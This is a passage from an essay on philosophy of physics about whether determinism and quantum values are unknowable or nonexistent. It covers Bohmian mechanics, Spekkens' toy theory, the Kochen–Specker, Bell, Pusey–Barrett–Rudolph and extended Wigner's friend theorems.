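In *Determinism and Indeterminism*, Werndl asks whether deterministic and random models that scientists actually use can replace each other. One example is the temperature in London, on a scale from 0 to 30 degrees. A deterministic model computes tomorrow's temperature from today's, *m*, as 4*m*(1 − *m*/30), so that 10 degrees leads to 26.7 and then to 11.9. If the thermometer shows only which of eight bands the temperature is in, a random model in which each band leads to one of two bands, with a chance of ½ each, gives exactly the same probabilities as the first model for every sequence of readings.

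A finer thermometer would show temperatures that the eight-band model doesn't allow. But for any margin of error, there is another random model that stays within it. Werndl concludes that if observations could always become more accurate, the evidence would not be evenly balanced, because any random model of this kind would eventually fail.

This doesn't work against Del Santo and Gisin, because they set no fixed limit on how many digits are definite. They can say that any digits somebody measures had become definite by then. *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020) says that classical mathematics and finite-information mathematics always agree on the outcomes of computations. Gisin infers that whether classical physics is deterministic is not a scientific question. He thinks the answer depends on whether one takes the exact numbers to be physically real or treats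 them as hidden variables, definite quantities added to the theory to make it deterministic.

### Whether determinism is an unknowable fact

A theory can always be made deterministic by adding variables that no measurement could detect, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, objects to the move for that reason. A religious person can say that every event is already written in "God's Encyclopedia", which only God can read. A secular person can say that the present state of the universe, including its undetectable parts, fixes the future. No discovery could refute either claim. Aaronson argues that a determinism true of every logically possible universe is too weak to threaten anybody's freedom, and that determinism gets its content from further requirements, such as simplicity or actual predictability.

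The complaint applies to Werndl's pointer moving along a list, which is a mathematical version of God's Encyclopedia. It applies less well to the exact digits of classical physics, because those belong to ordinary quantities such as position, under a short set of laws, and some possible universes don't work that way. *Some* deterministic description fits the world whatever happens, and anyone can know this. But the claim that the world's ordinary quantities and simple laws together fix its future could be false, and it may be impossible for anyone to check.

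Caprara and Vulpiani trace the difficulty to James Clerk Maxwell, who remarked in 1873 that the same antecedents never occur twice. They take this to mean that nobody can confirm that the same causes always have the same effects, because the same causes never recur. In *The Noninvariance of Deterministic Causal Models*, Suppes calls the idea that the world is deterministic "transcendental", meaning that for a broad class of theories no data could verify it. Del Santo, who favors an open future, concedes in *Indeterminism, causality and information* (2020) that it too remains a belief, because no experiment distinguishes it from determinism.

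That concession causes trouble for the premise that anything no record could carry does not exist. In a classical world, the lamp's distant digits either exist already or don't, and by Del Santo and Gisin's account no record could show which. If the premise holds without exception, there is no fact about whether the digits exist, so neither their absence nor indeterminism is a fact. To keep their conclusion, Del Santo and Gisin have to allow at least one fact that no record could carry.

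They could say that we know it by argument rather than observation, as Yudkowsky claims to know about his photon. But his measure of simplicity barely distinguishes between the two readings. Describing what the lamp has done after a thousand steps takes about a thousand bits, whether those bits were there at the beginning or appeared one at a time. The usual reading adds endless digits that have not yet made any difference, and the other adds a digit-producing process that nobody can describe. Gisin prefers the second because it fits our experience of time passing, but that reason would not persuade someone who thinks the experience is misleading.

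In his most recent proposal, Gisin suggests that there may be a maximum rate at which new information can come into existence, measured in bits per second per cubic metre. In quantum physics, this would limit how fast large groups of particles can become entangled, that is, linked so that no particle has a complete state of its own. Gisin calls the proposal very sketchy, and adds that it could have serious consequences for quantum computers, which depend on entanglement. If such a limit exists, experimenters might run into it, and people could then find out whether information is created as time passes.

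## Quantum mechanics: unknown values and missing values

Since the 1920s physicists have disagreed about whether a limit on information about a particle is also a limit on the particle, and in quantum mechanics theorems and experiments have settled part of the dispute. The theory describes a system by a quantum state, also called a wave function, which gives the probability of each result of any measurement. Suppose a laboratory prepares many electrons in the same state, then measures the position of half of them and the momentum of the rest. The results scatter by Δ*x* for position and Δ*p* for momentum, and the uncertainty relation sets a minimum for the product:

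Δ*x* × Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2

Here ħ is a constant of nature, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If the positions scatter by the width of an atom, the speeds must scatter by at least 580 kilometres a second.

The uncertainty relation compares results from different electrons, and it leaves open whether each electron had both a position and a momentum before measurement. But Werner Heisenberg, who introduced the relation in 1927, wrote in the same paper that a particle's path comes into being only when we observe it. *Bohmian Mechanics and the Quantum Revolution* (Goldstein 1995) quotes another remark in which he rejects the idea that the smallest parts of the world exist as objectively as stones and trees do.

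Heisenberg based his conclusion about paths on the premise that "the position of the electron" means something only if we can describe an experiment that would measure it. This premise is close to the positivists' view of meaning, and anyone who doubts that view will doubt the conclusion.

A better premise is that the quantum state is a complete description. No quantum state gives an electron both a sharp position and a sharp momentum, so if this premise is true, no electron has both. The premise is about electrons rather than what we can know about them, but it needs its own support. Erwin Schrödinger complained in 1935 that the prevailing doctrine was "having recourse to epistemology". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics*, he objected to the advice not to distinguish an object's state from what we can know about it.

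### From predictable to real

In the same year Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that the quantum state is incomplete. They proposed that if we can predict a quantity's value with certainty, without disturbing the system in any way, then something in reality corresponds to that quantity. They offered this as a sufficient condition for reality, not a necessary one. The argument about the lamp assumes that an unpredictable quantity is unreal, which does not follow from their criterion.

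David Bohm later gave a simpler version of their argument that uses spin, a quantity that always gives +1 or −1 when measured along any direction. A source sends one particle of an entangled pair to Alice and the other to Bob. If both measure spin along the same direction, their results are always opposite, so Alice's result lets her predict Bob's with certainty. If nothing she does can affect his distant particle, the criterion implies that his particle already had a value for that direction. She could have chosen any other direction, so his particle would have had a value for every direction. The quantum state does not contain all these values, so it would be incomplete.

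Locality is the assumption that Alice cannot affect Bob's particle. Einstein and his colleagues believed that a complete description was possible but did not say what it would look like.

### Two models with unknowable values

John von Neumann claimed in 1932 to have proved that adding hidden variables could not make quantum mechanics deterministic, and almost all physicists believed him. David Bohm published such a theory in 1952, and the physicist John Bell later wrote, "in 1952 I saw the impossible done." Bohm had rediscovered an idea that Louis de Broglie presented in 1927.

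In Bohmian mechanics every particle has an exact position at all times, and the wave function guides its motion. In the simplest case, a particle's velocity is ħ/*m* times the rate at which the wave function's phase (an angle) changes from place to place, where *m* is the particle's mass. In a two-slit experiment, an electron's starting position and wave function determine which slit it goes through and where it lands.

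In Bohmian mechanics, nobody can know a particle's starting position well enough to predict the outcome. *A Bohmian Analysis Of Afshar's Experiment* (2017) calls this limit "absolute uncertainty".

1. Let Ψ(*x*, *y*) be the wave function of the universe, where *x* stands for the positions of the particles under study and *y* for the positions of all other particles.
2. Assume that the probability of each arrangement of the universe is the square of the size of Ψ. Bohmians call this quantum equilibrium.
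3. Any record about the system, in a notebook or a brain, consists of other particles. It is therefore part of their actual arrangement, Y.
4. Given Y, the probabilities for *x* are proportional to the square of the size of Ψ(*x*, Y).
5. But Ψ(*x*, Y) is, by definition, the system's own wave function.

So no record can narrow down *x* further than the ordinary quantum probabilities do. People can measure a position as finely as they like, but the measurement narrows the system's wave function by the same amount. As with Breuer's observers, the limit exists because the knower is part of the world, and the particles have positions throughout.

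*In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* (Spekkens, 2008) describes an invented theory that is easier to follow. Its simplest system is always in one of four states, numbered 1 to 4. Two yes/no questions would identify the state, for example "Is it 1 or 2?" and "Is it 1 or 3?". Under the theory's knowledge balance principle, an observer can know the answer to at most one of them. The most anyone can know is therefore one of six things: "1 or 2", "3 or 4", "1 or 3", "2 or 4", "2 or 3" or "1 or 4".

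Suppose an observer knows that the system is in state 1 or 2, and it is in state 1.

| Step | Actual state afterwards | What the observer can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | It is 1 or 2 |
| She asks "Is it 1 or 3?" and gets yes | 3 | It was 1 before the question, and it is now 1 or 3 |
| She asks "Is it 1 or 2?" and gets no | 4 | It was 3 before the question, and it is now 3 or 4 |

After the first answer she knows what the state *was*. If the measurement always left the state alone, she would also know what it is now, which the rule forbids. So a measurement that finds "1 or 3" must either leave the system alone or swap states 1 and 3, and she cannot tell which it did. Here it swapped them, so the question "Is it 1 or 2?" now gets the opposite answer. Physicists see the same pattern when they measure a particle's spin along one direction, then a perpendicular one, then the original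 one again.

Spekkens reproduces many other quantum effects this way, including interference and the impossibility of copying an unknown state. *Is the quantum state real?* (2014) acknowledges that he imposed the rule without deriving it, but suggests that such a rule could arise if people lacked fine control over the system. In both models the values exist even though a limit like Heisenberg's holds for every observer, so the uncertainty relation cannot show by itself that such values don't exist.

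Spekkens admits that his theory cannot reproduce all of quantum mechanics. Its two failures correspond to theorems proved in the 1960s, one by Bell and the other by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker.

### Nine values that cannot all exist

Kochen and Specker proved that certain sets of quantum quantities cannot all have values of the simplest kind. Asher Peres and David Mermin later found a much shorter argument that uses two particles. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2021) presents it as arguably the simplest example. Z₁ is the spin of particle 1 along the direction *z*, X₂ is the spin of particle 2 along *x*, and so on. Each is +1 or −1. The product Z₁Z₂ is +1 if the two spins along *z* agree and −1 if they differ, and an experimenter can measure whether they agree without measuring either spin.

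| | | | Product of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₁Z₂ | +1 |
| X₂ | X₁ | X₁X₂ | +1 |
| Z₁X₂ | X₁Z₂ | Y₁Y₂ | +1 |
| **Column: +1** | **Column: +1** | **Column: −1** | |

An experimenter can measure the three quantities in any one row, or in any one column, together. Quantum mechanics predicts the product of the three results with certainty, whatever state the particles are in. Most of the products are easy to check. In the top row, Z₁ times Z₂ is by definition the agreement Z₁Z₂, so multiplying all three gives +1. The bottom row and the last column depend on the rules for multiplying the spin matrices, which give ZXY = *i* and XZY = −*i*, where *i*² = −1. The bottom row gives *i* × (−*i*) = +1 and the last column gives *i* × *i* = −1.

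If each of the nine quantities has a value of its own, the product of all nine is (+1)(+1)(+1) = +1 when multiplied row by row, but (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1 when multiplied column by column. A product cannot depend on the order of multiplication, so no such nine numbers exist. For example, writing +1 everywhere satisfies every requirement except the one for the last column. Changing the bottom right entry to −1 satisfies that requirement but violates the one for the bottom row, because every entry belongs to both a row and a column.

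Given these premises, assuming that the nine values exist leads to a contradiction, so nobody can learn them because, like the largest prime number, they do not exist.

1. Each quantity has a value before anyone measures it.
2. A measurement reveals that value.
3. The value does not depend on which other quantities the experimenter measures along with it.
4. The products come out as quantum mechanics predicts.

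None of them is about what people can know. Experimenters have tested the prediction with trapped ions and with photons. Budroni and colleagues point out that every such test needs some further assumption, because the experimenter has to be sure she is measuring the same quantity when she measures Z₁Z₂ as part of a row and as part of a column.

Bohmians keep line 4 and deny that measuring spin reveals a property the particle already had. In their theory the result depends on the particle's position, its wave function and the apparatus. Suppose a magnet splits a beam in two, an upward path counts as +1, and a particle in the top half of the beam goes up. If an experimenter reverses the magnet, an upward path counts as −1. Under suitable conditions the same particle starting from the same place still goes up, so the result is now −1. On this view, the theorem rules out a spin value that the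 particle had all along, but not a definite position and path.

### Bell's theorem

In the Peres–Mermin square, somebody who wants to keep the values can make them depend on what else an experimenter measures. Bell's theorem of 1964 concerns cases in which the other measurement takes place far away. Alice and Bob each receive one particle of an entangled pair. Each chooses between two settings, 0 and 1, and gets a result of +1 or −1. Suppose the particles carry values for both settings, *a*₀ and *a*₁ for Alice's and *b*₀ and *b*₁ for Bob's. Consider the quantity

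S = *a*₀*b*₀ + *a*₀*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₀ − *a*₁*b*₁ = *a*₀(*b*₀ + *b*₁) + *a*₁(*b*₀ − *b*₁)

If *b*₀ and *b*₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. S is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, so its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. For suitable settings, quantum mechanics predicts an average of 2√2, about 2.83.

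The same limit holds if whatever the particles carry from their source fixes only the probabilities of Alice's results and of Bob's, rather than the results themselves. Two premises are still needed: locality, that Alice's result does not depend on what Bob does, and freedom of choice, that the settings have no statistical connection with whatever the particles carry.

Experiments broke limits of this kind from 1972 onwards, but they had loopholes. In some, a signal about one setting could have reached the other side in time to affect the result, and in others the detectors missed most of the particles. In 2015, three teams each closed the main loopholes in a single experiment. At Delft, Bas Hensen and colleagues used electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart. Light takes about four microseconds to cover that distance, and each side chose its setting and finished measuring before a signal could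 arrive from the other. Over 245 runs they found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, conclude that no theory with local hidden variables describes nature, and that this will hold for any theory that replaces quantum mechanics.

According to the argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, locality implies values for every direction, and Bell showed that those values conflict with the predictions of quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that locality is false in any theory in which measurements have single, definite results, with or without hidden variables. Physicists still argue about this reading. One can instead give up freedom of choice, or hold that every result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe.

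Bohmians reject locality. In their theory each particle's velocity depends on where the particles entangled with it are at that moment, so how Alice turns her magnet can affect what Bob's particle does. She cannot use this influence to send him a message, because she would need to know the particles' positions more precisely than quantum equilibrium allows.

Bohm's law of motion also requires one true time order for distant events, which no experiment reveals. Physicists dropped absolute rest because the laws of physics worked without it. Bohm's law does need the hidden order, but other versions of quantum mechanics make the same predictions without one, which is a strong reason to doubt that Bohmian positions exist.

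Experimenters who sent entangled photons over 18 kilometres found that a hidden influence with a finite speed would have to travel at least about ten thousand times as fast as light. Del Santo and Gisin also set out a proof that an influence with any finite speed would let people send signals faster than light if it reproduced every quantum correlation. Nobody has yet carried out the experiment with three or four particles that would test this directly. The proof does not apply to Bohm's influence, which is instantaneous.

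### Whether more information would help

Bell's theorem leaves open whether someone with extra information could predict results better than is possible from the quantum state alone. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner proved that, under certain assumptions, nobody could. In their argument, Alice and Bob share an entangled pair and have a chain of 200 evenly spaced measurement settings, which alternate between them. Results at neighbouring settings almost always agree, and results at the two ends of the chain almost always disagree. The probabilities of the exceptions add up to only 0.012.

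Suppose that, given some extra information, Alice's result at the first setting will be +1 with probability *p*. Bob's result at the next setting must then be +1 with nearly the same probability, and so on to the end of the chain. But the last result is nearly always the opposite of the first, so *p* must be close to 1 − *p*, and both are close to ½. On average they differ by at most 0.012, and a longer chain can make the difference as small as we like, so the extra information does not help predict Alice's result.

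The argument assumes that Alice's probabilities do not depend on Bob's setting, even given the extra information. Colbeck and Renner derive this from a strong version of freedom of choice, which critics have questioned. Bohmians reject the assumption because, in their theory, exact positions would give better predictions, and Alice's probabilities given those positions do depend on Bob's setting. The theorem also covers only information that somebody could obtain, and nobody can obtain the positions in advance. Its conclusion is therefore about what people can know and is compatible with Bohmian positions.

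### Whether the quantum state is a fact

In Spekkens's theory, "1 or 2" describes what somebody knows about a system rather than a property of the system. A system in state 1 is consistent with both "1 or 2" and "1 or 3". Spekkens hoped that a quantum state could be a state of knowledge too. In 2012, Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph published a theorem that rules out the most natural way of doing this.

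Suppose two devices can each prepare a particle with its spin up along *z* or up along *x*. Suppose also that, as in the toy theory, either preparation leaves the particle in the same underlying state half of the time. If the devices work independently, both particles are in this shared state in a quarter of all runs, whatever the devices were set to prepare. Someone then performs a particular joint measurement on the two particles. For each pair of preparations, quantum mechanics gives one of its four possible results a probability of zero.

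| First device prepares | Second device prepares | Result that never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Up along *z* | Up along *z* | A |
| Up along *z* | Up along *x* | B |
| Up along *x* | Up along *z* | C |
| Up along *x* | Up along *x* | D |

Suppose the measurement sometimes gives C when both particles are in the shared state. The measuring device responds only to the particles' underlying states, which contain no information about how they were prepared. So it will also sometimes give C when the devices prepared *x* and then *z*, but quantum mechanics predicts that C never occurs for that preparation. The measurement must give some result, and A, B and D lead to the same contradiction. The contradiction also arises for any fraction above zero in place of a half, and with more particles the proof extends to any two different quantum states. The underlying state therefore determines which quantum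 state the particle is in, so the quantum state is a fact about the particle.

The proof assumes that each system has an underlying state that fixes the probabilities of results, that independent devices produce independent underlying states, and that the quantum predictions are right. Others have dropped the independence assumption and built models in which underlying states do overlap.

A Bohmian can accept all three premises, because the wave function is part of the theory's complete description of a system. But some Bohmians say that only the particles exist, and that the wave function of the universe is more like a law of nature than a thing. Many of them think the theorem does not threaten this view, since they count the wave functions of smaller systems as real features of those systems. Gao (2025), in *Can the ontology of Bohmian mechanics consists only in particles?*, argues that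 these two positions are incompatible. He says that to keep the law view, these Bohmians have to reject a key assumption of the theorem, and then they cannot explain the results of measurements.

### Results that somebody saw

Unlike in the earlier cases, somebody has observed the doubtful value in a case Eugene Wigner described in 1961. A friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory and sees one result. Wigner, outside, applies quantum mechanics to the whole laboratory, including the friend, and calculates a superposition of a friend who saw +1 and a friend who saw −1. David Deutsch added that the friend could send Wigner a message that she had seen a definite result, but not which one, without changing his calculation.

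Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues turned this puzzle into a theorem with three premises in 2020. Charlie and Debbie sit in separate sealed laboratories, and each measures one particle of an entangled pair. Outside, Alice and Bob each choose among three options. Alice can open Charlie's laboratory and ask him what he saw. Or she can reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, including the formation of Charlie's memory, and then measure the particle herself in one of two other ways. Bob has the same options with Debbie.

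1. Absoluteness of observed events: a result that somebody observed is a single event, and not relative to anyone.
2. No superdeterminism: the choices Alice and Bob make have no statistical connection with what their friends saw earlier.
3. Locality: given what the friends saw, Bob's choice does not change the probabilities of Alice's results, or hers the probabilities of his.

Together they imply that a certain combination of averages cannot exceed 6. Quantum mechanics predicts about 7.345, if it applies to observers and if Alice and Bob could reverse the laboratories. Unlike the Peres–Mermin argument, this one assigns values only to measurements whose results someone saw.

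When Alice reverses the laboratory, Charlie's result leaves no trace, even in Charlie's own memory. This makes it a better example than Caesar's breakfast of a past event that nobody could ever learn about, because the breakfast may have left some mark on the world's molecules. The theorem assumes that Charlie's result was a fact and works out what this and the other two premises imply for the records that Alice and Bob can compare afterwards. It doesn't use the argument that, because no trace remains, there was no result.

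If an experiment confirmed the prediction, something would have to go, and theories differ about what.

| Position | What it gives up | Was there a fact about Charlie's erased result? |
|---|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | Locality | Yes, the same for everybody |
| Theories in which large superpositions collapse | The application of ordinary quantum mechanics to laboratories | Yes, and Alice could not have reversed the measurement |
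| Superdeterminism | The independence of the choices | Yes |
| Many worlds | A single result | Both results occurred, in different branches |
| Relational views | Absoluteness | Yes for Charlie, but not for Alice |

*A review and analysis of six extended Wigner's friend arguments* (2023) explains how Bohmian mechanics keeps events absolute by allowing influences between distant particles. *Adlam's Frame* (2026) adds the possibility that later choices influence earlier events, and reports that several writers prefer to give up absoluteness.

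Giving up absoluteness is a large step. *The view from a Wigner bubble* (2020) explains that what the friend observed would then not be an event for Wigner. The events actual for him and those actual for his friend could not both be parts of a single spacetime. Even so, giving up absoluteness would not establish the conclusion of the argument about the lamp, because on a relational view there is a fact about what Charlie saw, and it holds for Charlie. *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) explains how strong the premise of absoluteness is, since it makes an observed event an event even for people who have not observed it. Most people believe this without noticing. If Ann sees that the lamp is on, we take it to be on for Bob as well.

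*Limits of Absoluteness of Observed Events in Timelike Scenarios* (2025) responds by dividing events into two classes, calling the friends' reversible results "Pseudo Events" and Alice and Bob's results "Truly-Observed Events". If the only reason for this division is that Alice can erase every trace of Charlie's result, it repeats the old inference from an absent record to an absent fact. The theorem offers a better reason, because anyone who is sure of locality and free choice can argue from the quantum predictions alone that the friends' results are not absolute.

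*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) adapts the Peres–Mermin square to one of these scenarios. Nobody has tested the theorem with real observers. In Bong's own experiment, a photon's path served as the friend, and few people would call that an observer. Howard Wiseman and colleagues have proposed using a human-level artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer, which Del Santo and Gisin regard as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

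### Müller on what theories can tell an observer

Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, argue that the puzzle is not specific to quantum mechanics. A theory has what they call Restriction A if, for some experiment, it gives no joint probabilities for what all the observers will see. The 2020 theorem implies that quantum mechanics, and any other theory that makes the same predictions, has this feature if we keep locality and the independence of the choices. They add that a theory that accounts for all observable statistics can have Restriction A only where no outsider could collect everyone's observations, since an outsider who could would be able to count how often each combination occurred.

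Jones and Müller also describe a case without quantum mechanics. Freya enters a closed laboratory, where a machine turns her into two identical copies on opposite sides of the room. Wigner asks which side she is on, and the machine destroys whichever copy is slower to answer. The surviving copy answers "the right". Jones and Müller hold that there was no single fact about which side Freya was on.

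They are right, but the reason is that "Freya" could refer to either copy. One copy was on the left, the other on the right, and the machine destroyed one of them. This description lacks only a rule for using the name, just as a description of the faintly glowing filament lacks only a rule for using the word "on". It doesn't matter that the laboratory was closed, because the question about Freya would be just as unclear if its walls were glass.

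Restriction A is a limit on what a theory provides. Bohmian mechanics violates locality but gives joint probabilities for everything the four people see, so the theorem alone does not rule out such joint facts. Jones and Müller likewise do not claim to describe what actually happens inside the sealed laboratory.

In his 2026 slides *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller goes further in this direction and leaves aside all questions about what the world is really made of. He asks instead what an observer should expect to see, including in experiments whose results only that observer can check. His example is the two-slit experiment. Quantum mechanics gives a probability that a spot will appear in some region of the screen, but no probability that the particle went through the left slit. In 2020 Müller had suspected that the question of the world's exact configuration has no answer. Leaving the question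 aside is a weaker position, and it is compatible with Bohm's answer that the particle went through one slit, determined by its starting position.
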